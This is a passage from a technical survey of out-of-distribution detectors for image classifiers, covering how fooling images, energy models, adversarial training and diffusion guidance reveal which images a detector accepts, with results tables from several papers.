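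In the line problem, the training points form two groups along a straight line, and anything off the line is out-of-distribution. In the circle problem, they follow a wavy circle with nothing inside it. The haystack problem has nine features that vary randomly and one that is constant, so an input is in-distribution only if the constant feature has the right value. Ten dimensions can't be plotted directly, so the haystack plot shows the detector's confidence against the constant feature's value.

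| Detector | Line | Circle | Haystack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine (a smooth boundary around the data) | Two blurred hills; some points off the line outrank points on it | Fails, accepting the whole disc | Fails, with equal confidence everywhere |
| Mahalanobis distance | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Local outlier factor (density of nearby training points) | Works, but rejects the gap between the groups | Works | Better, but still fails |
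| Autoencoder with a one-unit bottleneck | Works | Poor | Poor |
| Same autoencoder, with a Mahalanobis distance on its errors | Works | Better, but insufficient | Close to ideal |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses each input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error marks the input as out-of-distribution. Widening the narrow layer to two or eight units improved the line and circle plots but made results on the haystack slightly worse. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, clearly beat the first three detectors in the table on all three problems. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of training points, so Krumbiegel and colleagues had to fit it to a subsample for the haystack.

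The plots show errors that a single accuracy figure would hide. The Mahalanobis score peaks at the mean of the training points, which for a circle is the empty middle, so the detector is most confident that points are in-distribution where there are no data. The cause of its failure on the haystack is less clear. Krumbiegel and colleagues attribute it to the number of dimensions, but the treatment of the constant feature may matter as much. That feature has zero variance, so the covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse. A pseudo-inverse would ignore this feature, the only one that matters here, while adding a small constant to the diagonal would make the detector extremely sensitive to it.

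Even in two dimensions, someone has to decide what a correct plot looks like. The reference plot for the line problem marks the gap between the two groups as in-distribution because a model might interpolate across it. The local outlier factor marks the gap as out-of-distribution, which would be the better choice if no real data ever falls there.

### Climbing the score and sampling from it

A grid is useless for images. With ten values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, it would have $10^{3072}$ points. The alternative is to search for images that score high, and the simplest search is gradient ascent:

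1. Choose a starting image $x_0$, such as random noise, a grey square or a photograph.
2. Compute the score $S(x_i)$ and, by backpropagation through the network, its gradient with respect to every pixel.
3. Take a step of size $\eta$ uphill, $x_{i+1} = x_i + \eta\,\nabla_x S(x_i)$, and clip any pixel that leaves the valid range.
4. Repeat until the score passes the threshold or stops rising.

The result is a single image near a local maximum, and another starting point may lead to another maximum. Langevin sampling adds random noise at each step, so that the search keeps moving and visits many images:

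$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_x S(x_i) + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\alpha I).$$

With small steps and a long enough run, the images visited by Langevin sampling follow the density proportional to $e^{S(x)}$. These samples can look very different from an image that maximises the score. For example, if $S(x) = -\lVert x\rVert^2/2$ in 3,072 dimensions, $e^{S}$ is proportional to a standard normal density. Gradient ascent ends at the origin, but Langevin samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units away from it, because almost none of the probability is near the peak.

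The scale of the score affects sampling but not detection. On a ten-class network, the maximum softmax probability lies between 0.1 and 1, so $e^{S}$ is at most about 2.5 times as large for the best image as for the worst. Almost all possible images are noise, so sampling in proportion to $e^{S}$ would return noise. Multiplying the score by a large constant concentrates the samples on high-scoring images but leaves the detector's decisions unchanged, because the threshold scales with the score. Images produced by Langevin sampling therefore depend on a choice of scale that is not part of the detector.

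### Fooling images

The best-known pictures of this kind come from research on classifiers. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network would assign to a given class with high confidence. They used AlexNet, trained on the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet, and LeNet, trained on handwritten digits. They had hoped the images would be recognisable.

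Most of the searches used evolution instead of gradients. A program mutated images at random and kept the highest-scoring one found so far for each class. When it mutated pixels independently, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that LeNet classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. The program did much better with images drawn by a small pattern-generating network, which tend to have symmetry and repetition. AlexNet's median confidence in these images reached 88.11%, similar to its confidence in natural photographs. Gradient ascent from the average ImageNet image also produced mostly unrecognisable images, with confidence reaching 99.99%.

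The baseline detector scores an image by its maximum softmax probability, so it accepts any image with 99.99% confidence at every practical threshold. Nguyen and colleagues' results therefore apply to this detector, although they did not study detectors.

They explain this by how a classifier divides the space of images between its classes. The region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that contains training images, so an image deep inside this region, far from any boundary, gets high confidence even if it resembles no training image. Ascent on confidence contains no term that keeps the image close to the data, so it can succeed by producing only the features that distinguish one class from the others. Many of the evolved images contain such features. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the animal's orange and the blue of water. Some images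 repeat one element many times, and removing the copies often lowered the confidence slightly, which suggests that AlexNet relied more on parts than on their arrangement.

### A failed picture or an accurate one?

One can take these images as accurate pictures of an accepted set that has little to do with semantics. Nothing in the definition of the accepted set requires its members to be recognisable, and the network did give these images their scores. The search could also have found recognisable images, since people had already used the same pattern-generating networks to breed them on a public website, and AlexNet's label for those pictures was often related to the breeder's own. The fooling images are also not just quirks of one set of weights. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights, each gave about 64% of the other's fooling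 images the same label, although only about 6% of the images got at least 99% confidence from both.

The opposite view is that the pictures fail as explanations, because they show regions of image space that have no bearing on how the network treats photographs. Pixel evolution, pattern evolution and gradient ascent produced three visibly different kinds of image from the same network, so none of them can be *the* picture of what it accepts. Retraining gives further support to this view. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images to ImageNet as an extra class and trained a new AlexNet. Its error rate was similar to the old one's, but the median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. A large part of the accepted set had changed with little effect on photographs. (The same remedy failed for LeNet, which evolution could still fool after 15 rounds of retraining.)

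Each view is right about a different claim. A fooling image proves that the detector accepts at least one nonsense image, which anyone can verify by running the detector on it. It is weak evidence about which features raise the score of an ordinary photograph. The red stitching suggests that some of the same features raise both scores, but a picture alone cannot establish how much they contribute on real images.

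### Restricting the search

One way to get recognisable pictures is to restrict the search and leave the network unchanged. This needs no retraining, so it works for off-the-shelf detectors. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual approach as maximising a response minus a penalty for unnatural images. The penalty may suppress fine, high-frequency detail. Many methods also shift, rotate or rescale the image at each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third option is to search only among the outputs of a generative model. This gives the most realistic pictures, but then we can't tell what comes from the network and what comes from the generator.

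The first two techniques worked on older networks but break down on modern ones. Fel and colleagues compared visualisations of a vision transformer with ImageNet photographs and found that the visualisations had far too much energy in the high frequencies. A Fourier transform describes an image by the strength of each frequency (its magnitude) and the position of its waves (its phase). Their method, MACO, prevents the excess by fixing the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimising only the phases. Experiments on human vision suggest that phases matter more than magnitudes for recognising objects.

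Fel and colleagues tested whether the pictures show more than one network's peculiarities by giving them to other classifiers. VGG16 assigned 90% of MACO's pictures made for a ResNet to the intended class, compared with 20% for the earlier Fourier method. They also measured the pictures' plausibility with a nearest-neighbour out-of-distribution score, and MACO's were closer to real images of the class on all three networks tested.

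MACO was designed for a classifier's logits and internal units, but a detector's score can replace them in the formula. This would search a narrower set of images than plain ascent does, looking for the highest-scoring image among those with the frequency content of an average photograph. Static would no longer appear in the visualisation, even though the detector would still accept it.

### Training the score to draw

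The other way to get recognisable pictures is to change the network. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, start from the overall level of an image's logits, which the softmax ignores. Ordinary training therefore leaves this level undetermined, and they use it to define a density over images,

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z} = \frac{e^{S_{\text{energy}}(x)}}{Z},$$

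where $Z$ is an unknown constant. The energy score of an ordinary classifier has the same formula, but its training gives much less reason to expect sensible gradients. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training does raise this score on in-distribution images, and a short calculation agrees. If a training step could move the logits of an image with label $y$ directly, it would change logit $i$ in proportion to $\mathbb{1}[i=y]-p_i$, and the energy score would change at the rate

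$$p_y - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

This is positive whenever the correct class has the largest logit. But adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine how the score varies between images, which is the variation ascent follows.

Grathwohl and colleagues' model, JEM (joint energy-based model), adds the missing term by also maximising $\log p(x)$. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, the gradient is

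$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial S_{\text{energy}}(x)}{\partial\theta} - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\!\left[\frac{\partial S_{\text{energy}}(x')}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

Training a joint energy-based model (JEM) raises the scores of real images and lowers the scores of images sampled from the model by Langevin dynamics. If the sampler finds nonsense images with high scores, the next update lowers those scores. This resembles retraining on fooling images, except that it happens at every training step. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses JEMs, and notes that Langevin steps from an arbitrary input tend to move it towards images the model rates as more probable.

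JEM's CIFAR-10 samples show recognisable classes. Its classification accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard Wide-ResNet. Its detection results, given here as AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, are mixed.

| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, maximum softmax | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| JEM, maximum softmax | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
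| JEM, log density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Glow, log density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Good generated images are poor evidence that a model detects foreign images well. JEM's training draws images to shape the model's log density. As a detection score, this log density avoids Glow's extreme reversal on house numbers, but on two of the three sets it performs much worse than the confidence of an ordinary classifier, even though following that classifier's gradients to draw images produces noise. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) reports a related mismatch in an energy model of handwritten digits, where the checkpoints with the best detection were not consistently those with the best generated images.

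### Training against small changes

Small, deliberately chosen changes to a foreign image can make many detectors accept it. Adversarial training defends against such changes by including them in the training data, and it also makes a network's gradients more readable. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, apply it to both kinds of data. Their method, RATIO, minimises

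$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert\le\epsilon_i} L\big(y, f(z)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert\le\epsilon_o} L\big(\text{uniform}, f(z)\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ weights the two terms. Around each training image, the network must give the correct label even for the worst nearby image $z$. Around each foreign image, taken from 80 Million Tiny Images, it must give equal probabilities to all classes. For CIFAR-10 the outer radius $\epsilon_o$ is 1, which amounts to changing each colour value by about 2% of its range if one spreads the change evenly. Faint patterns within these distances can no longer do much to the confidence on the training data, so raising it requires larger and more coherent changes.

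Augustin and colleagues wanted a robust classifier that also explains its decisions. They tested the explanations by changing an image to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen class, while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the original. The table compares four of their CIFAR-10 models, with AUROC and confidence averaged over several out-of-distribution datasets. The score is the maximum softmax probability.

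| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | Mean confidence on foreign images (%) | What appears as confidence rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.2 | 94.2 | 62.0 | High-frequency noise |
| Adversarial training, in-distribution only | 90.8 | 88.9 | 55.8 | Class features |
| JEM | 92.8 | 75.0 | 69.7 | Class features with many artefacts |
| RATIO | 93.5 | 95.0 | 33.9 | Class features |

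The class features include pointed ears for cats, antlers for deer and wheels for cars. They also appear when the starting image is out-of-distribution. JEM and the model adversarially trained only on in-distribution data gave high confidence before strong features were visible, while RATIO's confidence generally rose as the features appeared. JEM is also poor at detecting out-of-distribution images after small changes have raised its confidence in them, and Augustin and colleagues say they cannot confirm Grathwohl and colleagues' claim that JEM "does not confidently classify nonsensical images".

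The ordinary model produces noise and RATIO produces antlers, although their AUROCs are almost the same. RATIO was trained to have readable gradients, so its pictures do not represent an off-the-shelf detector, even one with the same architecture and a similar test result. The same applies to JEM's pictures.

Grathwohl and colleagues point out that adversarial training, like JEM's training, searches for images that activate the network strongly and then reduces their effect. This similarity may explain why a defence against small changes also teaches a network to generate images. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) develops the connection into a single probabilistic framework covering both kinds of training.

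### One energy function for ImageNet

Energy models were limited to small images for years because sampling is slow and training is unstable. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (October 2026) trained one on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. A fixed encoder compresses each image to a code of 32 × 32 × 4 numbers, their Transformer Energy-Based Model (TEM) assigns an energy to this code, and a decoder turns codes back into images. As in JEM, training lowers the energy of real images and raises that of the model's own samples. These samples come from 40 Langevin steps, starting from noise or from earlier samples. An extra training term aligns TEM's internal features on real images with those of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network.

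The largest TEM reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 3.82. This measure compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. DiT, a diffusion transformer of similar size, scored 9.62 without guidance and 2.27 with it.

TEM's energy is the sum of three terms, computed from early, middle and late layers, and one can sample from each separately. Samples from the early term alone had local texture without global structure, those from the middle term had object layout without fine detail, and those from the late term had coarse content. Few visualisations split a score by depth, and this one shows directly that texture contributes to the total energy.

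The samples are closer to maxima than one would expect from the name "Langevin". TEM uses a step size of 500 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the steps were small enough for the theory to hold, these settings would correspond to multiplying the score by 400,000 before sampling. Longer runs also produce less varied pictures. Going from 40 to 80 steps raised precision, a measure of realism, from 0.65 to 0.81, and lowered recall, a measure of variety, from 0.65 to 0.51.

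Lee and colleagues use negative energy as the detection score and ImageNet's validation images as the in-distribution set. They compare this score with scores from three generative models, DiT, SiT and a version of SiT aligned with DINOv2. Each model's score is its error in predicting the noise or the denoising direction on the test image. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | Textures | Places365 (scenes) | SUN (scenes) | Average |
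|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEM | 0.904 | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.640 | 0.717 |
| DiT | 0.777 | 0.439 | 0.669 | 0.505 | 0.598 |
| SiT | 0.733 | 0.426 | 0.621 | 0.513 | 0.573 |
| SiT with alignment | 0.780 | 0.438 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.549 |

TEM has the best average, although DiT does better on Places365. Aligning SiT with DINOv2 did not improve its average, so Lee and colleagues argue that alignment alone cannot explain TEM's advantage. They call detection a secondary capability and include no classifier-based detectors in the comparison. An average of 0.717 is modest for a model that generates ImageNet classes this well.

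The pictures and the detection scores also come from different settings of the same network. TEM's main ImageNet samples follow the energy for a chosen class, such as snail or lemon. The detection score uses the energy with the class label left blank, a setting the network learned because training dropped labels at random in 15% of cases. A realistic image of a lemon therefore shows what has low energy under the label "lemon". One would have to sample with the label blank to see what the detector accepts.

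## What do generative models draw when a detector guides them?

Plain ascent on a detector's score has no term that keeps the image natural, and a generative model can supply one. Let $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ be the density of the images that a generator produces. Guidance changes the target of the sampling to

$$q_\lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{gen}}(x)\,e^{\lambda S(x)}}{Z_\lambda},$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the guidance strength and $Z_\lambda$ makes the total probability one. (Earlier $\lambda$ denoted the detector's threshold, which does not appear in this formula.) At $\lambda = 0$ the samples are the generator's ordinary output. As $\lambda$ grows, they shift towards those of the generator's images that the detector scores highly. Noise is so improbable under a good generator that the detector's score for noise hardly matters, unless $\lambda$ is very large.

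### Adding a score to a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from mixtures of a clean image $x_0$ and standard normal noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the step number $t$ rises. The network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The prediction also gives the direction in which noisy images become more probable: if $p_t$ is their density at step $t$, then $\nabla \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$.

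Sampling from $q_\lambda$ requires the same direction for noisy versions of the new target. Their density is

$$q_{\lambda,t}(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda}\int p(x_t\mid x_0)\,p_{\text{gen}}(x_0)\,e^{\lambda S(x_0)}\,dx_0 = \frac{p_t(x_t)}{Z_\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda S(x_0)}\mid x_t\big],$$

and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

$$\nabla\log q_{\lambda,t}(x_t) = \nabla\log p_t(x_t) + \nabla\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda S(x_0)}\mid x_t\big].$$

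The expectation covers every clean image that could lie under the noise, which is too many to score. Scoring $x_t$ itself would not help, because an off-the-shelf detector has learned from clean images and its score for static says little about the picture that will emerge. The usual shortcut is to score the average of the possible clean images, which Tweedie's formula computes from the predicted noise:

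$$\hat x_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t] \approx \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

One guided step then runs as follows:

1. Predict the noise in $x_t$ and compute the clean estimate $\hat x_0$.
2. Compute $S(\hat x_0)$ and backpropagate through the detector and the denoising network to get $\nabla_{x_t}S(\hat x_0)$.
3. Replace the predicted noise by $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \lambda\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}S(\hat x_0)$.
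4. Take the ordinary denoising step with this corrected prediction.

Neither network needs retraining, but the score must have a usable gradient.

The shortcut is inexact because the score of an average image is not the average of the scores, and early in sampling $\hat x_0$ is an average of many possible images. For a one-dimensional example, suppose that the generator produces a standard normal distribution and the score has a single peak, $S(x) = -x^2/2$. The target is then normal with variance $1/(1+\lambda)$, but a deterministic sampler that takes very small steps and uses the shortcut ends with variance $e^{-\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 1$ the variance is 0.37 instead of 0.50, and at $\lambda = 3$ it is 0.05 instead of 0.25. The samples vary less than the target distribution, so a lack of variety in guided images need not come from the detector.

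### When guidance returns the training distribution

In the density-ratio framework of Zhang and colleagues, the in-distribution density is the base density times the semantic score $s(x)$, up to a constant. If the generator reproduces the base distribution, the detector's score is $S = \log s$ and $\lambda = 1$, then

$$q_1(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,s(x) \propto p_{\text{in}}(x),$$

so the guided samples follow the in-distribution density. Any other strength distorts it. The table continues the example of four kinds of image, with the street photographs of base B as the generator and the ratio to base B as $s$.

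| Image | Ratio to B | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse on grass | 16 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.980 |
| Horse indoors | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Cow on grass | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Car on road | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |

In the in-distribution data, horses on grass outnumber horses indoors by 8 to 1. Guidance at $\lambda = 2$ raises this to 64 to 1. The detector gives the indoor horse a ratio of 2 and accepts it at the earlier threshold of 0.3. But someone who looked at a hundred guided samples would find only one or two horses indoors and might conclude that the detector requires grass.

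Guided samples also differ from a fair sample of the images the detector accepts. Drawing images from the generator and discarding those that score below the threshold gives a fair sample without any gradients. With base B and a threshold of 0.3, a fifth of the images pass and half of those are cows, whereas no guidance strength in the table gives more than 10% cows. Filtering shows which of the generator's images pass, while guidance shows the highest-scoring images the generator can make. Filtering requires many draws when almost none of the generator's images pass.

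The choice of generator matters even when $\lambda = 1$. If the score were still the ratio to base B but the generator were trained on the farm photographs of base A, the shares would be 0.829 for horses on grass, 0.026 for horses indoors, 0.145 for cows and under 0.001 for cars. Cows would appear nearly twice as often as in the training data, only because the farm generator draws so many of them.

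Most detectors have no known base, so there is no strength $\lambda$ at which their guided samples should match the training data, and someone has to choose it. If the score rises without limit, as the energy score does, increasing $\lambda$ keeps moving the samples further past the training data. In the earlier example of two normal distributions with means 0 and 1, the guided samples have mean $\lambda$, so they match the data at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 5$ their mean is four standard deviations above the data's mean.

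### Guiding a generator away from its classes

The most detailed published pictures of detector guidance come from *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It guides Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, towards images that a detector rejects rather than accepts, and then trains a better detector on those images. It computes two scores from an existing classifier, a ResNet-34 trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

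Image-level guidance lowers the energy score. If the classifier is confident that an image shows a hen, this score depends almost entirely on the hen logit, so guidance moves the image in nearly the direction that lowers that logit fastest. Feature-level guidance lowers the nearest-neighbour score. Both methods change the pixels using gradients that pass through the same network, and their names refer to whether the score comes from the logits (image-level) or the features (feature-level).

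The sampler adds each gradient in two places. One term, with strength $\rho$, differentiates with respect to the noisy image $x_t$, as in the derivation above. The other, with strength $\mu$, differentiates with respect to the clean estimate $\hat x_0$ and so skips the denoising network. The method also averages the score over small random perturbations of $\hat x_0$ to steady the gradient. Image-level guidance targets the density $p_{\text{gen}}(x)\,e^{-\lambda S_{\text{energy}}(x)}$. An appendix formula in *GOOD* reverses the sign of the exponent, but the gradient in the main text is correct.

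The generator does not start from images in general. Its prompt is "A high-quality image of the" followed by the name of a training class, which Gao and colleagues chose to keep the samples near the training data. To follow the prompt $c$ closely, the sampler combines two noise predictions,

$$\hat\epsilon = (1+\beta)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \beta\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t),$$

where $\varnothing$ is a blank prompt. One network can make both predictions because its training blanks the prompt at random, a procedure that *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), another method for making training outliers, sets out step by step. The prompt therefore has its own guidance strength, $\beta$, and pulls towards the class while the detector's gradient pushes away from it.

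### What appears as the guidance grows

With both guidance strengths at 0.1, the samples stay close to the named class. As the strengths rise to 2 and then 5, the samples diverge further in style, subject and setting. At 5, image-level guidance produces surreal colours, unnatural materials and distorted scenes, but loosely keeps the object's outline or context. Feature-level guidance at a strength of 4 leaves the image realistic but adds unusual details, such as distorted fur on cats and unfamiliar postures in birds. For the CIFAR-100 class "mouse", the samples range from realistic mice to cartoons and images that are almost symbols.

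The samples' energy scores confirm the trend. Gao and colleagues generated 500 images at each of 25 combinations of $\rho$ and $\mu$. The scores moved further from those of real validation images as either strength rose, and $\rho$ had the larger effect. The guidance therefore changes the score it is supposed to change, which isn't guaranteed with an approximate sampler.

In pictures of hens, the guidance often changes the comb, feathers and claws. Gao and colleagues conclude that it acts on the regions the classifier relies on most. This is plausible, because following the energy gradient lowers the hen logit, which should damage the features that support it. But a prompt for a hen fills the picture with hen parts, leaving little else for the guidance to distort, and the hen-like shape that survives probably comes more from the prompt than from the detector.

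The contrast between the two kinds of guidance is also hard to interpret because their strengths, 5 and 4, are not on a common scale. The two scores have different ranges, and Gao and colleagues multiply the nearest-neighbour distance by five before taking its gradient. Weak image-level guidance also leaves images realistic. The contrast could mean that the energy score depends on the overall look of an image and the nearest-neighbour score on details, but a fair comparison would match the two sets of pictures on how strongly a third detector rejects them, or on the share of real training images that score lower.

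### Does training on the pictures help?

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on 12,500 images from image-level guidance and 10,500 from feature-level guidance. The table shows percentages averaged over four foreign datasets, with the 100 ImageNet classes as the in-distribution set.

| Generated training images | Score at test time | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Energy | 48.68 | 89.46 |
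| Image-level guidance only | Energy | 32.23 | 92.29 |
| Feature-level guidance only | Energy | 32.93 | 91.98 |
| Both | Energy | 30.82 | 92.81 |
| Both | Unified score | 17.70 | 96.28 |

Training on the generated images lowers FPR95 by about 18 points. Either kind of guidance achieves most of this alone, and combining them adds only one or two points. The remaining 13 points come from a "unified" score at test time, a weighted sum of the energy and the nearest-neighbour distance. Its weight depends on how far the distances in the whole test set diverge from those of in-distribution validation images. The detector therefore adapts to each foreign dataset as a group, which it couldn't do if it judged one image at a time, so 30.82% is the fairer figure for comparison with earlier methods. Even that figure shows only that the images are useful for training, not that they represent the original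 detector well, since images can make good training examples for many reasons.

### Reversing the sign

If the same method followed the gradient up instead of down, it would generate images that the detector accepts. The prompt would have to be blank or very broad. A prompt for a hen already produces images that a detector trained on hens accepts, so adding guidance would reveal little more about what the detector accepts.

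Gao and colleagues ran the reversed guidance once, as a check. They trained a small diffusion model on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and a classifier on five of them, then generated samples without guidance, with guidance towards high energy scores, and with guidance towards low ones. They plotted the samples with t-SNE, a technique that arranges high-dimensional features on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. Samples guided towards high scores formed tight clusters in the regions of the five known classes, while those guided towards low scores fell in the gaps between regions. In this small case, guidance towards high scores evidently does lead to the known classes. But the plot shows only points, so it doesn't reveal whether the images contain whole animals, typical backgrounds or some texture common to the five classes.

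No published work appears to have used a generator that can produce ordinary photographs to show such images for an off-the-shelf detector. The closest work uses generators that can produce only images the detector should reject.

### Searching for outliers that detectors accept

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, wanted to test detectors on more foreign images than a fixed dataset contains. A generator $g$ turns a short code $z$ into a foreign image, and the search looks for codes whose images the detector accepts most confidently. The target density over codes is

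$$p(z) \propto e^{S(g(z))/T}.$$

This is the guided target from the start of this section, with $\lambda = 1/T$ and codes in place of images. Yoon and colleagues set $T = 1$ after rescaling each detector's scores to unit variance on in-distribution data, so that guidance strength is roughly comparable across detectors.

Each foreign dataset has three kinds of generator. An affine generator rotates, shifts, scales or shears a real foreign image, with five numbers controlling the transformation. A colour generator changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The third is StyleGAN2, a generative network that turns a 64-dimensional code into a new image. It is trained on either house numbers or CelebA faces, so every code should still produce a house number or a face.

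The search needs scores but no gradients. At each step it makes a small random change to the code and keeps the change if the score rises. Otherwise, it keeps the change with probability $e^{(S_{\text{new}}-S_{\text{old}})/T}$. Occasionally accepting a lower score lets it escape local maxima, where a simpler search that changed one coordinate at a time got stuck. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps for each test and kept only the highest-scoring image from each search, so the pictures are extreme cases rather than typical samples from the target density.

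They tested 14 detectors with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set. Two density models and a plain autoencoder were already known to fail on house numbers, and the search found blurry, nearly uniform images that these three accept as in-distribution. The other 11 detectors had AUROCs between 0.935 and 0.998 on ordinary house numbers. The table gives AUROCs for five of these 11, with real foreign images ("clean") and with the images the search found.

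| Detector | House numbers, clean | Affine | Colour | StyleGAN2 | Faces, clean | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 | 0.796 | 0.046 |
| Normalised autoencoder (an energy model) | 0.935 | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.005 | 0.874 | 0.098 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 | 0.992 | 0.736 |
| ATOM (adversarial training on hard outliers) | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 | 0.998 | 0.771 |
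| CSI (self-supervised features) | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.484 |

Four of these detectors perform almost identically on clean house numbers, but their results differ widely under the search. Each foreign image in the comparison is the best of about 2,000 attempts, so the low figures don't mean that the detectors usually fail on foreign images. Even so, only 2 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images scored higher than the top-scoring generated house number for the Mahalanobis detector, compared with about 6,900 for CSI. The Mahalanobis detector failed this badly even though its developers' procedure uses 1,000 house-number images to set its layer weights.

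CSI's resistance to affine and colour changes probably comes from its training, which used similar transformations. Three detectors whose training protects them against tiny changes to each pixel were still vulnerable to affine changes, which lowered their AUROCs from 0.94–0.99 on clean house numbers to 0.57–0.75.

### What the accepted outliers look like

The generated images differ by detector. The Mahalanobis detector confidently accepts pink and cyan images. SSD, which measures a Mahalanobis distance in self-supervised features, consistently accepts generated photographs of blond white women. ACET, a classifier trained to have low confidence near foreign images, tends to accept faces with one particular expression.

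These descriptions come from looking at panels of pictures. Independent evidence supports the colour bias, because the Mahalanobis detector also has the lowest AUROC of the 11 strong detectors on both house numbers and faces when the search can change only an image's colours. The claims about hair and expression have no comparable test. The faces in a panel could look alike because faces with those features really do score as more in-distribution, or because many searches happen to end in the same region of the generator's code space.

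Yoon and colleagues also tested each detector on the images found with the others. Detectors of similar design, such as several classifiers trained on auxiliary outliers, tended to accept each other's images. Outlier Exposure and CSI, which work on different principles, each rejected the images found with the other. At least for these two, then, the images reveal something about the particular detector. If they showed only what the generator draws badly, images found with either detector would probably fool the other too.

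StyleGAN2 did not always confine the search to realistic images. At some latent codes it produced something like noise, although this did not happen when Yoon and colleagues sampled from it normally. They could not prevent this and kept the noisy images, since noise is out-of-distribution too. A search that keeps only the highest score does not penalise codes that normal sampling would rarely draw, so it can find the few that produce unrealistic images.

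Like the fooling images, these pictures prove that a detector accepts particular images it should reject. But they cover only the accepted images that look like house numbers or faces, and leave out the dogs, ships and trucks that the detector should accept.

### Pictures of an embedding or a class boundary

Some diffusion-based methods produce pictures that resemble GOOD's without consulting a detector's score on the image at all. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, say that their method, Dream-OOD, lets people see and understand the outliers it imagines. Its purpose is again to make training data. It first trains a new image encoder so that the embedding of each training image lines up with the text embedding of its class name, the one that Stable Diffusion uses in its prompts. It then proceeds in three steps:

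1. Find training images whose embeddings are unusually far from their $k$-th nearest neighbours, which suggests that they lie at the edge of the training data.
2. Add Gaussian noise to such an embedding several times and keep the version farthest from the training embeddings.
3. Put this embedding in the prompt in place of the class name and let Stable Diffusion draw the result.

As the noise variance rises, Dream-OOD's pictures that start from "jellyfish" or "ladybug" gradually turn into something else. They depict directions in the embedding that Dream-OOD learned. The detector is a classifier trained later on 100,000 of these images, so the pictures can't explain its score. A small move in the embedding also doesn't necessarily cause a small change in the picture. Gao and colleagues show some Dream-OOD samples that have lost the intended subject entirely and others that look just like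 training images, and for this reason they designed their own method to score the image itself.

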